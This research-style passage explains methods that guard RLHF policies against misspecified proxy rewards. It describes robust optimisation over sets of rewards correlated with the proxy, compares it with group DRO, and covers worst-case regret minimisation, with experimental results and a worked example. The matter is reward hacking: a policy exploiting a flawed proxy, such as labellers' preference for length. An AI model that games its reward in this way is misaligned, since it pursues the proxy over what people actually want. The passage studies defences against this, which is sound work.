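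Liu and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments and one RLHF task, with five random seeds each. In the RLHF task, a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward. The method's policies did best on worst-case reward, as expected from their training, and stayed competitive with the older method on true reward. A reward-model ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the starting model and did worse on worst-case reward.

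The developer has to choose ρ without access to the true reward. The team tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward. For the RLHF task, this was ρ = 0.4, which is a very cautious assumption. In the best-of-N example, a correlation of 0.4 does not guarantee any improvement, even at N = 4.

The set of correlated rewards and a set of data groups protect against different errors.

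| | Worst mixture of groups | Worst correlated reward |
|---|---|---|
| What can change | Each group's share of the data | The reward of any response |
| What stays fixed | The data and labels within each group | Average, spread and correlation with the proxy on the starting model's responses |
| What the developer must supply | Groups, or a way to infer them | A value for ρ |
| Responses absent from the data | No protection | Strong penalty |

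In the earlier example, all labellers judge summaries by $c + 0.5\,\ell$, where coverage $c$ and length $\ell$ have a correlation of 0.8 and readers need only coverage. Every group has the same preference for length, so group DRO keeps it. The labellers' reward has a correlation of 0.98 with coverage, so a set with ρ = 0.98 contains the true reward. This gives the policy some protection against an error that comparing domains could not reveal.

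However, this protection also restricts coverage-related changes nobody would object to, because the set includes rewards that penalise them and the method does not learn which rewards in the set are plausible. The method limits how the policy can change but does not identify length as the fault.

A second version narrows the set of rewards to weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. The worst reward's weights then show which features the policy neglects, and a designer can use them to revise the proxy, provided the list includes the features that matter. In the traffic simulation, the proxy used speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, while the true reward replaced speed with commuting time. This version lost some of its advantage when the test rewards included features missing from training, such as commuting time.

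Training for the worst-case reward can also be too cautious to be useful. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) minimise the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the difference between the reward a policy earns and the reward the best policy would earn under the same reward function. A reward function that scores every response low produces little regret, so it has little influence on training.

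Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with proxy rewards of 3, 2.5 and 0, and the true rewards may differ from these by up to one point in total. Maximising the worst-case reward gives the first two responses a probability of 50% each, while minimising the worst-case regret gives them 75% and 25%. Both policies limit the loss if the top score is wrong, but only the second favours the response that the proxy ranks first.

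For a language model, the training code approximates this by adding a bonus to the rewards of sampled responses. The bonus is larger for responses that score well but have a low probability, and the code allows for larger reward errors as the policy moves away from the starting model. Gold reward peaked at 1.43 with this method, 1.27 with GRPO and 1.20 with PPO. Training for the worst reward reached only 0.79, so guarding against every plausible error worked less well than trusting the proxy. These peaks come from the best policy in each run, and a developer without a gold reward would still have to decide when to stop training.
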